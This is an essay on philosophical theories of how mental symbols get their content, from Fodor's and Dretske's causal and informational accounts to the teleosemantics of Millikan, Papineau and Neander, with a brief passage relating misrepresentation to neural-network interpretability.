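None of this explains how symbols refer to things. Block describes a computer that, when a user types 3 + 4, converts the numerals to the binary strings 11 and 100, computes 111 and displays 7. Its circuits would do the same even if the strings stood for nothing.

Fodor's view of how children learn words has the same gap. In Block's reconstruction, a child learns "chase" by testing hypotheses about what it means, which she has to frame in symbols she already has. Philosophers have had little success defining such words in simpler terms, such as "chase" as "try to catch". So she must already have a single inner symbol, CHASE, and guess that "chase" means the same. Many readers resisted this conclusion because it suggests that people are born with symbols for most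 of what they later learn words for. Even if Fodor's view is right, it explains only why the English word means what CHASE means, not why CHASE is about chasing.

### Loar's version of Ramsey

Brian Loar's chapter in Mellor's *Essays on F. P. Ramsey* (1980), "Ramsey's theory of belief and truth", interprets Ramsey's 1927 paper as an early form of functionalism. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's typical causes and effects make it the belief it is. According to *Ramsey on judgment*, Loar explicitly modelled his own account of judgment on Ramsey's.

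In Loar's account, the words after "believes that" label a state by its place in a system of causes and effects, rather like the numbers on a temperature scale. For example, someone who believes that the knife is in the drawer and the scissors are too will tend to believe that the knife is in the drawer. If she also wants the knife, she will tend to open the drawer, and if she looks in and sees no knife, she will tend to give up the belief. A state with the right place in the whole pattern is the belief that the knife is in the drawer, whether or not it has parts like words. In *Must Beliefs be Sentences?*, Loar (1983) contrasted this theory with the strategy of explaining the content of beliefs by the meaning of inner sentences.

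Block pointed out that his own strategy is wrong if there are no inner sentences, and that Loar's, which Stephen Schiffer also pursued, cannot explain what inner sentences mean if they exist and differ from public ones.

I think the bigger difficulty for Loar is that he has to mention knives to describe his pattern. The belief must tend to go away when the knife is not there to be seen, and anyone giving this sort of account has to explain which outside things count and why. Loar does without inner names, but he still needs something to tie the belief to the knife.

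### What inference can fix

Loar's theory is about whole beliefs. Gilbert Harman, Field and Block applied a similar idea to symbols. They held that a symbol gets its meaning at least partly from how people reason with it. Philosophers call this view conceptual role semantics, and it works best for logical words.

Suppose a thinker who accepts "p" and "q" tends to accept "p AND q", and one who accepts "p AND q" tends to accept each part. If these steps never lead from truth to falsehood, then "p AND q" is true whenever both parts are true, by the first step, and false whenever either part is false, by the second. This settles all four rows of Ramsey's table. For "NOT", suppose a thinker accepts "NOT p" when she rejects "p", and rejects "NOT p" when she accepts "p". If it is correct to accept truths and reject falsehoods, "NOT p" must be true exactly when "p" is false. This is close to what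 Ramsey wanted when he explained "not" by disbelief. Block's own example is the conditional "if Felix is a cat, Felix is an animal". It leads someone who accepts that Felix is a cat to accept that he is an animal, and someone who wonders whether Felix is an animal to check whether he is a cat.

People also reason badly, and Block left open whether a symbol's role should include mistakes like the gambler's fallacy.

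The inferences that fix the meaning of "horse" are harder to identify. If only inferences that look true by definition count, such as the one from "cat" to "animal", then "cat" and "dog" have the same role, as Block admitted. If every inference counts, two people who disagree about whether tigers are dangerous mean different things by "tiger". Block therefore replaced sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity.

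That would not help with reference, because two people can reason in exactly the same way and refer to different things. Block adapted an example from Hilary Putnam in which a distant planet, Twin Earth, has a duplicate of everyone here. A teenager on Earth and her duplicate both think "Michael Jackson struts". Michael Jackson on Earth does strut, but his double cannot and uses a stuntman. The teenager's thought is therefore true and her duplicate's is false, although their heads are alike in every relevant respect.

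### Reaching outside the head

Harman responded by extending conceptual roles to include a symbol's links to things outside the body. On his view, a symbol means red partly because red objects cause its use, and a symbol means danger partly because of how it affects action. Block calls such roles "long-armed", while his own include only what happens inside the body.

Suppose an astronaut lands on Twin Earth in a lake of a substance that looks like water but isn't, and radios home "Surrounded by water". What he says seems false, though his word is now connected with the stuff in the lake. Harman therefore appealed to the normal context in which the astronaut uses the word. To explain what "elm" means when used by someone who cannot tell elms from beeches, he included the word's role in the minds of experts who can. Block objected that Harman would have to extend the role of a name like "Aristotle"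 through a series of speakers back to Aristotle himself, which would make the outer part of the role a theory of reference under another name.

Block preferred to divide meaning into two parts. The first is the symbol's role inside the head, which explains why a man whose trousers are on fire jumps into a pool, and why his duplicate jumps into a pool of the other liquid. The second is the symbol's relation to what it refers to. Fodor had joked that if the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were a procedure for looking up a sentence in a library book, it would not even be a question about Napoleon. Block could reply that the second part of the meaning makes the question about Napoleon, so the first part doesn't have to.

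Field had already defined the first part precisely in 1977. In his account, two sentences have the same role for a person if she would think them equally probable given any other sentence. Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence would require a billion of these probabilities, far more than anyone keeps track of. Block thought the more serious problem was that adjusting probabilities does not explain how people come up with new hypotheses.

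The two-part theory separates the questions well but does not answer the second one. Block wrote that the exact nature of the outer part did not matter for his purposes, and suggested that a causal theory of reference might supply that part.

### Kripke's chain

Field had the same hope in 1972, and took it from Saul Kripke's work on names. Russell had earlier held that a name like "Cicero" refers by way of a description, such as "the denouncer of Catiline". But that description contains another name, "Catiline", so the explanation has to start somewhere else. Russell started it with things the thinker is directly acquainted with.

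Kripke also argued that the description can be wrong. In Block's version of one of Kripke's examples, Moses might have been an Egyptian fig merchant who made up the stories about the bulrushes and the burning bush. Most people would say that in that case Moses existed but did not do what the Bible says he did.

On Kripke's account, someone first gives a person or thing a name, perhaps while pointing to it. Others learn the name from her and pass it on, forming a chain, and a speaker centuries later still refers to the person or thing first named. Each speaker who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If someone hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he starts a new chain.

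Because of this condition, the account cannot be the reduction Field was looking for. To intend to use "Napoleon" for the man other people call Napoleon, a speaker must already be able to think about what other people refer to, and that is the kind of ability that needs explaining. Kripke did not claim to have explained reference without presupposing it, and Field did not think anyone expected a purely causal theory to work. Michael Devitt tried to give a naturalistic version, in which perception starts the chain and causal links between speakers replace the intention. But someone who points at a horse and says "Bess" is also pointing at its flank and at a brown patch, and something about her thought has to determine which of them she is naming.

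It is harder to explain how the inner symbol HORSE refers than how the name "Bess" does, because nobody baptised HORSE and no speaker passed it on to another. Field's programme needed a relation between a simple inner symbol and its object that did not depend on anyone's already meaning or intending something. The relation also had to allow HORSE to still mean horse when a cow in the dark triggers it. In the 1980s Fred Dretske and Fodor looked for that relation in the information a symbol carries and in what causes it.

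## Information and causes: Dretske and Fodor, 1981 to 1990

If Judy and Trudy are identical twins, a photograph of Judy looks equally like both of them. It is a photograph of Judy because she stood in front of the camera, and it would still be of her if it had come out looking nothing like her. In a 1977 paper, Dennis Stampe argued from such cases that causes can determine what a representation is of when resemblance does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the causal theories of the 1980s to that paper. Fred Dretske made the idea more exact in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), where he replaced causation with information.

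### What a signal carries

In the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s, an event generates more information the more alternatives it rules out. A throw of a fair die rules out five of six equally likely results and generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. Engineers mostly need averages over many signals. Dretske needed to know what one particular signal carries, and Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined it by two conditions. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

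P(s is F, given r and k) = 1, and P(s is F, given k alone) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some.

Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is brown and the information that it is a horse, but not that it is a brown horse, because the combination might have a probability below 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain. If C gives B a probability of 0.91 and B gives A a probability of 0.91, C may give A a probability of only about 0.83, even though both links exceed 0.9. Finally, someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls doesn't know that it is red, so it would be odd to say they have the information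 that it is. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in a commentary called *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, though not fatal to Dretske's general plan.

These probabilities must reflect lawful connections, not just counts of what has happened. If two telephones always ring together by coincidence, neither ring carries information about the other. A thermometer carries information about the room it is in because it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F. This is not true of the room next door, even if the temperature there is the same. Dretske also had to set some possibilities aside. For example, the spring in a measuring instrument could break, but people who use the instrument treat the spring as fixed. He called such background facts channel conditions and admitted that the choice of them is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic.

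Information in this sense exists whether or not anyone interprets it, which makes it attractive to naturalists. The obvious proposal is that a mental symbol means what it carries information about, but this does not allow for error. A signal carries the information that a horse is present only if a horse is present, yet people often think that a horse is present when there is none.

### Horses and cows at night

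Suppose a woman has an inner symbol, HORSE, and meets 100 animals. Fifty are horses, 40 are cows she meets by day, and 10 are cows she meets at night. HORSE fires for every horse and, because she cannot see well in the dark, for every cow at night. It never fires for a cow by day. It therefore fires 60 times.

| What HORSE might mean | Probability that this is present, given HORSE | Mutual information | Errors |
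|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 50/60, about 0.83 | about 0.61 bits | 10 |
| horse or cow at night | 60/60, or 1 | about 0.97 bits | 0 |

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning whether HORSE fired reduces uncertainty about what is there. Half the animals are horses, so the uncertainty about whether an animal is a horse is 1 bit at first. If HORSE does not fire, which happens 40 times in 100, no uncertainty remains. If it fires, the odds are five to one that the animal is a horse, which leaves 0.65 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.39 bits, so learning whether HORSE fired removes 0.61 bits. The uncertainty about whether an animal belongs to the group made up of horses and cows at night is 0.97 bits at first, because the split is 60 to 40, and learning whether HORSE fired removes all of it.

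The second reading does better on both measures, and on that reading she never makes a mistake. On Dretske's definition, HORSE does not carry the information that a horse is present, since 0.83 is less than 1. Fodor (1984) gave this disjunction problem its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*. A lower threshold would not solve it. If 0.8 were enough, HORSE would carry the information that a horse is present, but it would still carry the disjunctive information, and more reliably. And if 20 of the 50 cows had gone by at night instead of 10, the probability of a horse would fall to 50/70, or about 0.71, and HORSE would no longer carry that information about horses, only because more of the cows went by at night.

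In 1999 Robert Rupert reversed the ratio. On his view, a symbol means the kind of thing that triggers it most efficiently, measured by how often meeting that kind of thing makes the symbol fire. HORSE fires in 50 of her 50 encounters with horses but only 10 of her 50 encounters with cows, which favours horses. But "horse or cow at night" also has a perfect score, 60 out of 60, and Rupert excludes it only because he restricts the theory to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. Knives are not a natural kind, so his theory would not extend to the knife on the table.

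### Training and good light

Dretske's own solution was to look at how the symbol was formed. On a map, blue ink means water because map-makers use it to carry that information, and it still means water when someone puts it in the wrong place. Dretske thought that learning gives a structure in the head its meaning in a similar way, without anyone assigning it. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her, until some structure in her head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds, so her belief is false.

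Suppose the woman learned about horses only by day, from the 50 horses and the 40 daytime cows. During her training HORSE fired only for horses, so the probability of a horse given HORSE was 1. The ten cows at night came later, and applying HORSE to them was a mistake.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor objected that no principled line separates the period when someone is learning from the period after. He also asked what would have happened if a cow had walked past in the dark on the last evening of her training. HORSE would have fired, so it seems just as accurate to say that she had learned to respond to horses or to cows in the dark, and had not yet met such a cow. The teacher would no doubt have corrected her, because he meant her to learn about horses, but a naturalistic account cannot appeal to what the teacher meant.

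This objection is especially damaging because Dretske used the same kind of test himself. All water contains oxygen, so every sample that a child learns to call water also carries information about oxygen. Dretske explained that her symbol still does not mean oxygen, because she would not respond to rust or air, which also contain oxygen. So what she has learned depends partly on how she would respond to samples she has never met. By the same reasoning, if a child would apply her "horse" symbol to a cow in the dark, that should count against the symbol's meaning horse.

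Dretske could treat daylight as a channel condition and ignore what happens without it. Doing so amounts to a different repair, which Stampe had suggested and Fodor briefly favoured, in which a symbol means whatever would cause it under normal or ideal conditions. In good light, at close range and with nothing in the way, only horses cause HORSE.

But Fodor came to think that this fails too. If only horses in good light cause HORSE under those conditions, we still need a reason to say that it means "horse" and not "horse in good light". Even if it means "horse" by day, it might mean "horse or cow" after dark, when both horses and cows cause it. The conditions are also hard to state. An owl-watcher and an astronomer need darkness, and the one description that covers every case, "conditions in which the thinker makes no mistakes", assumes that we already know what her symbols mean.

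### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's replacement, in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990), relies on his observation that mistaken uses of a symbol depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. A cow in the dark triggers HORSE only because it looks like a horse and horses trigger HORSE. If someone learned to recognise cows in the dark, horses would still trigger HORSE. The account does not single out any special period or conditions.

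In the Stanford Encyclopedia's statement of the theory, a symbol "X" means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If any Ys that are not Xs cause "X"s, their doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs' causing "X"s. That is, Ys would not cause "X"s if Xs did not, but Xs would still cause "X"s if Ys did not.
3. The dependence holds at a time and is not merely a matter of which connection came first.

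The third condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food already did, but their salivation did not mean food.

HORSE appears to pass the test. A causal law links horses to it, and cows at night cause it only because horses do. It therefore means "horse" and is wrong the ten times a cow causes it. How often each animal causes HORSE doesn't affect its meaning. If 90 of the 100 animals had been cows at night, it would still mean "horse" but would usually be wrong.

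The disjunctive reading is harder to exclude. In the example, only horses and cows at night trigger HORSE, so if condition 2 concerns only animals that are neither, "horse or cow at night" meets it trivially. The condition therefore has to compare properties, and being a horse is a different property from being a horse or a cow at night. The law that horses trigger HORSE does not depend on the broader law that horses and cows at night trigger it, because teaching her to recognise cows in the dark would break the broader law and leave the one about horses intact. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor gave one explanation of how his theory avoids the disjunction problem in 1987 and another in 1990, and neither is quite the same as this one.

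### Breaking the connection

To decide whether cows at night trigger HORSE only because horses do, we need to know what would happen if horses did not trigger it. Robert Cummins, in the chapter *Covariance II*, pointed out that horses could fail to trigger HORSE in more than one way. His example was shrews that people mistake for mice, but the same argument applies to cows and horses. Cows in the dark and horses both produce a horsey look, which triggers HORSE.

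| What changes | Do horses trigger HORSE? | Do cows at night? |
|---|---|---|
| The horsey look stops triggering HORSE | no | no |
| Horses stop looking horsey, perhaps because of a disfiguring disease | no | yes |
| Cows at night stop looking horsey | yes | no |

Fodor needs the first row when he asks what would happen if horses did not trigger HORSE, because in the second row cows still trigger it. But when he asks what would happen if cows did not trigger it, he needs the third row and must ignore the first. Cummins admitted that he had no decisive argument against using a different rule for each question, but he doubted that anything so contrived could be why a symbol means "mouse".

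He also told a story about a tribe that needs mice for a potion. Mice have become very rare, so the children learn to catch them by practising on shrews. He claimed that the children's symbol means "mouse", even though they would never have connected it with mice without the shrews. Fodor answers with the third condition, which counts only a child's present dispositions, however she acquired the symbol. This answers the story but not the table example, because that example is about present dispositions.

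### Which link in the chain

The table shows a worse problem for Fodor. In the first row, the connection between the horsey look and HORSE breaks, and the connections between HORSE and both horses and cows break with it. In the second and third rows, the connection with the look survives. So the connections with horses and cows depend on the connection with the look, which does not depend on them. By Fodor's conditions, HORSE therefore means "horsey look", and she makes no mistake about the cows, because they do look horsey in the dark. Measuring information has the same problem. A look that is present exactly when HORSE fires scores 0.97 bits, as much as the disjunction.

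Fodor discussed this problem in 1990. The version above assumes that horses have only one look, but they affect the senses in countless ways, from the front and from behind, by their neighing and by their smell. Dretske had noticed that such inputs may share no physical feature, only the information they carry. This is some reason to think that HORSE means horses rather than the inputs. But Fodor's theory needs one law on which all the others depend, and Dretske's point does not supply it. If a thinker goes deaf to neighing, horses still trigger HORSE by their looks. If horses change so that they no longer affect her senses in any of the old ways, the old looks and sounds would still trigger it. So neither the law connecting horses to HORSE nor the law connecting any one look to it is fundamental, and the theory may assign HORSE no meaning.

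A related problem arises when people cannot tell two things apart. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, people called both jade. Anything that stopped jadeite from triggering the symbol JADE would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa, so the dependence is symmetrical and JADE means neither.

### Whether the dependence comes from meaning

It is also unclear why cows should be able to trigger HORSE only because horses can. HORSE is presumably some pattern of neural firing, and many things might set off such a pattern independently of horses. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa gave the example of a microelectrode, which would trigger it whether or not horses did, contrary to condition 2. For cows, the natural explanation of the dependence is that the thinker mistakes the cow for a horse and HORSE means "horse". But this assumes the meaning of HORSE, which Fodor wanted to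 explain by the dependence.

Fodor had a general answer to charges of circularity. He accepted that the link between a thing and its symbol often depends on a person's beliefs and inferences, as it must with protons, which nobody can see. But he held that a theory of meaning need not mention them, because "it's the existence of a reliable mind/world correlation that counts". Cummins compared this to defining caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought was heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. That definition avoids the word "heat" but explains nothing. Cummins seems right about protons. If the only available account of how protons trigger PROTON refers to what other symbols mean, Fodor has stated a condition in naturalistic terms without showing how anything meets it. Fodor's answer is stronger for simple perceptual symbols, because eyes and nerves might connect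 horses with HORSE without any other symbol.

### Unicorns, Vulcan and Bess

Causal theories have to explain how UNICORN gets its meaning, since no unicorn has ever caused anyone to think of unicorns. Fodor's laws connect properties, so one can reply that there is a law by which unicorns would cause UNICORN, even though none exist. Alternatively, UNICORN may be built from simpler symbols for a horse, a horn and having, as in Russell's treatment of the fairy king. Causal theorists can also say that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary. They usually say this about AND and NOT, which can get their meaning from the rules of inference that Block and others described.

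The reply about laws does not help with Vulcan, the planet that some astronomers once believed lay inside Mercury's orbit. Vulcan would have been a single object, and laws do not connect symbols with single objects. The same limitation applies to objects that exist, since no law connects the symbol BESS with one particular horse, however often her owner sees her. Ramsey's "a" and "b" named particular objects, but Fodor's theory at best covers symbols for kinds and properties. Stampe's version, which relates individuals, suits names better, but the disjunction problem returns whenever another brown mare makes the owner think of Bess.

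### The same problem in neural networks

In a forum dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth (as johnswentworth) and Steve Petersen (2025) argue that researchers who study neural networks by correlation have run into the same difficulty. They often look for an activation vector that is active exactly when horses are involved. If a network's vector behaved like HORSE, it would match the label "horse" in 90 of the 100 cases and "horse or cow at night" in all of them, and a researcher might conclude that it stands for several things when the network had made ten mistakes. Wentworth and Petersen suggest asking what training selected the vector to do, an idea that Dretske (in his 1988 theory) and others had developed for brains. The strongest comment under the dialogue rejects that suggestion and locates the error in what the state leads the system to predict.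 If an observer whose horse neuron fires confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night". Researchers can test this by activating the vector and seeing what the network predicts. But an expectation of a horse also has content, and it could equally be an expectation of something that looks like a horse by torchlight. The proposal avoids this regress only when the prediction is about the system's own next input, as when a language model predicts a token.

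## Biological function: Millikan, Papineau and Neander, 1984 to 2017

Dretske and Fodor explained a symbol's meaning by what causes the symbol, and had trouble accounting for errors, such as when a cow seen in the dark causes HORSE. In 1984 Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each proposed to explain meaning by the symbol's function instead. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood, even if it cannot pump. If an inner state has a function in the same way, it can also fail to perform it, which might explain how the state can be wrong. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantics.

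### What a thing is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the historical account of functions, this is because past hearts helped animals to survive and reproduce by pumping, and animals have hearts today partly for that reason. The noise played no such part. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, put the idea roughly as follows. An item has the function of doing F if it meets one of two conditions:

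1. It is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of features it shares with them, and it exists because they did F.
2. It comes from a device that had the function of doing F in those circumstances, and that normally does F by producing items like this one.

Hearts meet condition 1. Condition 2 covers what Millikan calls derived functions. A chameleon has a mechanism for matching its skin colour to whatever it is sitting on. When it sits on a brown branch, its brown colour has the derived function of matching that branch, even if no chameleon has ever been that shade before.

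On Millikan's account, a thing can have a function that it cannot perform. Robert Cummins had proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Millikan found this definition useful for some scientific explanations, but it implies that clouds have the function of making rain and that a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. On her account, such a heart does have that function, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did, and calling it defective only compares it with that history.

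Godfrey-Smith and others count only fairly recent selection in deciding what a trait is for. A penguin's flippers, for example, descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but they are not for flying now.

A thing can also fail at its function most of the time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although nearly all of them die without doing so. He applies this to the alarm call that vervet monkeys give for eagles. Suppose they give the call 100 times, five times for an eagle and 95 times for clouds or aeroplanes. The probability of an eagle given the call is then 0.05, far too low for the call to carry the information that an eagle is present. But a monkey benefits from looking up only when there is an eagle, because doing so may then save its life. Those five occasions explain why monkeys respond to the call as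 they do, so on Papineau's view the call means "eagle" and is false the other 95 times.

### Producers and consumers

In Millikan's theory, every representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it, and natural selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water and other beavers dive for cover. The slapping beaver is the producer and the diving beavers are the consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, as when its visual system sends a signal to the mechanism that controls its movements.

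The slap's meaning depends on the past occasions when diving helped beavers enough to explain why they still dive. Danger was nearby on those occasions, and without it diving would have wasted energy. A slap therefore means that there is danger where and when it occurs. Millikan calls danger a "Normal" condition for the consumers' success, with a capital N because such conditions need not be common.

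The beavers also needed oxygen to dive successfully, but the slap does not mean that there is oxygen. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their introduction to a volume of essays on Millikan, explain that the times and places of slaps vary with those of danger, whereas oxygen is present whether or not a beaver slaps.

Neander raised a harder version of this objection in 1995. A frog gains nothing from catching a fly if the fly is infected or a crow is standing behind the frog. The signal that makes the frog snap might therefore seem to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the frog's visual system could not have the function of producing signals with such a specific meaning, because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about whether the fly is infected or a crow is behind the frog. This reply seems reasonable, but it makes the signal's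 content depend partly on what the producer can detect, and Millikan had focused mainly on the consumer in her early statements of the theory.

### The bee dance

Millikan's favourite example shows how an animal can represent a relation without having a symbol for it. A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, making a series of short runs. The direction of a run varies with the direction of the nectar from the hive relative to the sun, and its length varies with the distance. Other bees follow the dance and fly off to find the nectar. In round figures, the rule might be this:

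| The run | Where the nectar is |
|---|---|
| 30° to the right of vertical, for 1 second | 30° to the right of the sun, 1 km away |
| 30° to the right of vertical, for 2 seconds | 30° to the right of the sun, 2 km away |
| 50° to the left of vertical, for 2 seconds | 50° to the left of the sun, 2 km away |

Each change in the bee's dance corresponds to a particular change in the location of the nectar, and Millikan calls this correspondence a mapping rule. For example, if the bee runs for longer at the same angle, the dance represents a greater distance in the same direction. No part of the dance is a label for "30° to the right" or for "2 km". The mapping rule gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before. Ramsey had suggested that a relation between two names could stand for a relation between two people. In the bee's dance, the angle between the run and the vertical stands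 for the angle between the nectar and the sun.

Many rules connect dances with places, which is why Nicholas Shea later objected that a mapping by itself explains too little. For example, a rule that pairs a run 30° to the right with nectar 30° to the left is just as systematic as its mirror image. Millikan picks out the right rule by looking at the occasions when dances led earlier bees to nectar, since those successes explain why bees still follow dances. On those occasions, a run to the right went with nectar to the right. If a bee now dances to the right when the nectar is on the left, the dance is false and the other bees fly to the wrong place.

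Ramsey needed a fact of this kind to connect the first place in "Andrew loves Beatrice" with the lover, and a history of successful use could in principle provide one. But the dance represents only one relation, between a hive and a food source, while a language has many names and relations. A bee cannot rearrange its dance to represent that the hive is 2 km from the nectar in the opposite direction, so there is little reason to think the dance has separate symbols for hive and nectar. Millikan extends her theory to sentences, where replacing "Fred" with "Ginger" changes whom the sentence is about, and the history then also has to explain what connects each name with its bearer.

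The dance also differs from a human belief in that it both describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to go there. Millikan (1995) calls this a "pushmi-pullyu" representation. A human belief leads to action only together with a desire, and Papineau's theory starts from desires.

### Papineau, Dretske and Neander

In Papineau's theory, desires get their content first. A desire is for whatever effect led natural selection or learning to favour it. A belief's content is then the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desire. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief she acts on is true if there is food in the fridge, because that is when going there satisfies her desire. This resembles Ramsey's account of the chicken, but Papineau also explains what makes an action useful.

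Critics replied that people have desires that selection could not have favoured, such as wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree, or wanting sunny weather, which no desire can bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau could answer that such desires combine concepts that got their content from other beliefs and desires, but this answer would need more detail.

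False beliefs can also lead to success. In one of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. Its thirst has fulfilled its function, but its belief about the stream has not, because the belief was supposed to direct the monkey to where water was. Papineau also considers people who overrate their popularity and are more enterprising as a result. He accepts that such a belief may be useful because it is false, but he argues that beliefs also have the function of guiding people towards what they want, and that this function determines their content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 will be disappointed if she is not popular.

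Dretske kept his account of information and added functions to it. On his new view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to do so. He saw that a state's function could be described in more than one way, and he illustrated the problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down to the low-oxygen sediment they need. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

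In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske used learning to explain how a state's content could matter to what an animal does. Suppose Ramsey's chicken already has a brain state that occurs when it sees a certain kind of caterpillar. After several unpleasant meals, this state comes to make the chicken turn away. On Dretske's account, learning made the state a cause of this movement because the state indicated those caterpillars, and so gave it the function of indicating them. What the state indicated therefore helps explain why the chicken turns away.

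But the state also indicated the look of the caterpillars, and without that look the chicken could not have learned to avoid them. It is still unclear which of the two the state represents. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that theories like Dretske's, which explain content by past evolution or learning, have persistent trouble assigning determinate contents while leaving room for error.

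In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Neander sets out to explain only perception, and her theory addresses this problem directly. In her view, a visual system has the function of responding to red things by entering a certain state, RED, if selection favoured it for doing so. RED then represents red. Light from a red object also causes RED, but selection favoured responding to the light only as a means of responding to the object. This asymmetry resembles Fodor's, but it comes from the history of selection. It gives Neander a reason, which Fodor lacked, to say that a perception is about an object and not about how it looks. Some critics doubt that this asymmetry condition is consistent with the rest of her theory.

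Millikan objected that a representation need not carry information to do its job. Someone may conclude from misleading evidence that Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and happen to be right. According to Ryder and colleagues, Millikan argued that such a belief is true and just as useful to the mechanisms that rely on it as one that carries information. Neander can reply that her theory covers only perception, whereas this belief was inferred.

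### The frog

Frogs snap at small, dark things that move past them. These are often flies, but a frog will also snap at a passing speck of dirt. Fodor argued in 1990 that appeals to function cannot say what the signal in the frog's brain means. If all the small, dark, moving things around a frog were flies, snapping at the one would be exactly as useful as snapping at the other, and we could describe the signal's function either way. Teleosemanticists have given different answers:

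| Account | What the signal means | Reason | Is it false when caused by dirt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | snapping helped frogs in the past because it got them food | yes |
| Papineau | flying insect | catching insects is the specific job of the prey-catching system | yes |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | the visual system responds to these features and cannot detect nutrition | no |

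Papineau's answer depends on what he calls specific functions, an idea he took from Neander. If blood carries too little oxygen, the lungs may be at fault even though the heart is pumping normally, so pumping is the heart's specific function. Similarly, if a frog catches a fly but gets no nourishment from it, the fault may be in its stomach. The signal belongs to the system that catches prey, so its content concerns the catch and not the digestion. In 2003 Papineau thought the content was indeterminate, because the signal could equally belong to a larger system for filling the stomach or digesting food. His later argument is a good reason to limit the content to the catch, but it less clearly favours "flying insect" over "edible thing", since the frog catches both at the same moment.

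On Neander's view, a healthy frog that snaps at dirt has made no perceptual mistake. A frog's signal can still be false in other cases, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which are neither small nor dark. According to *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her book, she requires that an animal be causally sensitive to what it perceives and that its brain be able to extract this information from the retinas, which rules out nutrition as something the frog perceives.

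Other philosophers have tried to combine these answers. Nicholas Agar proposed "small, dark, moving food". Martínez suggested something like "fly", because belonging to that natural kind explains why small, dark, moving things are so often nutritious.

Paul Pietroski's 1992 story about imaginary creatures called kimu makes Millikan's answer look strange. The kimu acquire a mutation that lets them detect red and makes them like it. They climb hills at dawn to see the red sky, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. The mutation spreads only because it keeps kimu away from snorf. Millikan accepts that the state that red things cause in a kimu means something like "no snorf this way". But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will walk into a group of them if someone plants a red flag there. Papineau replies that the story is easy to misread. He grants that it would be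 natural enough to connect the state's content with danger if kimu used the state only to get away from snorf. But if they also used it to find apples and avoid blood, he argues, only the content "red" would explain their success in all these tasks.

Each of these theories gives a reason for its answer, so disagreement alone does not count against any of them. The disagreement would be more serious if only intuition could settle it, but Peter Schulte proposed testing the theories empirically in *How Frogs See the World* (2012). He and Neander have both argued that Millikan's answer does not fit the way scientists explain vision. Scientists usually suppose that the brain works out an object's visible features before anything else about it. This favours Neander's answer if the question is how the frog sees, but an explanation of why snapping keeps the frog alive has to mention food. There may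 be no further fact about whether the signal really means the visible features or the food. Bergman (2021) accepts some indeterminacy in the frog, comparing it to vagueness, but thinks there is good reason to expect that it does not extend to human beliefs.

Papineau's reply about the kimu supports this. A person may look for a fly to add to a collection, to feed to a pet or to chase out of the kitchen. A speck of dirt would not do for the collection or the pet, and whether the fly is food is irrelevant to chasing it out. "Fly" explains her success in every case. The more ways an animal uses a state, the fewer contents explain its success in all of them, though more than one may remain.

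### Swampman

Donald Davidson described a more general difficulty in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence a collection of molecules forms an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the historical account no part of him has a function. When he reaches for a cup, he therefore has no belief about it. Most people find this hard to accept, especially if Swampman has the same conscious experiences as Davidson, because then it can seem to him that something red is in front of him, and that already looks like a state with content.

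Millikan accepts the result. She had described an accidental double herself, and in 1989 she compared its heart to fool's gold, which has many of the marks of gold without being gold. Other biological categories depend on history too. A creature that formed by accident in a swamp would be nobody's offspring, whatever it looked like. The offspring example shows that some categories depend on history, but it does not show that representation is one of them. Swampman would find the cup as reliably as Davidson would, and naturalists had wanted to use content to explain that kind of success.

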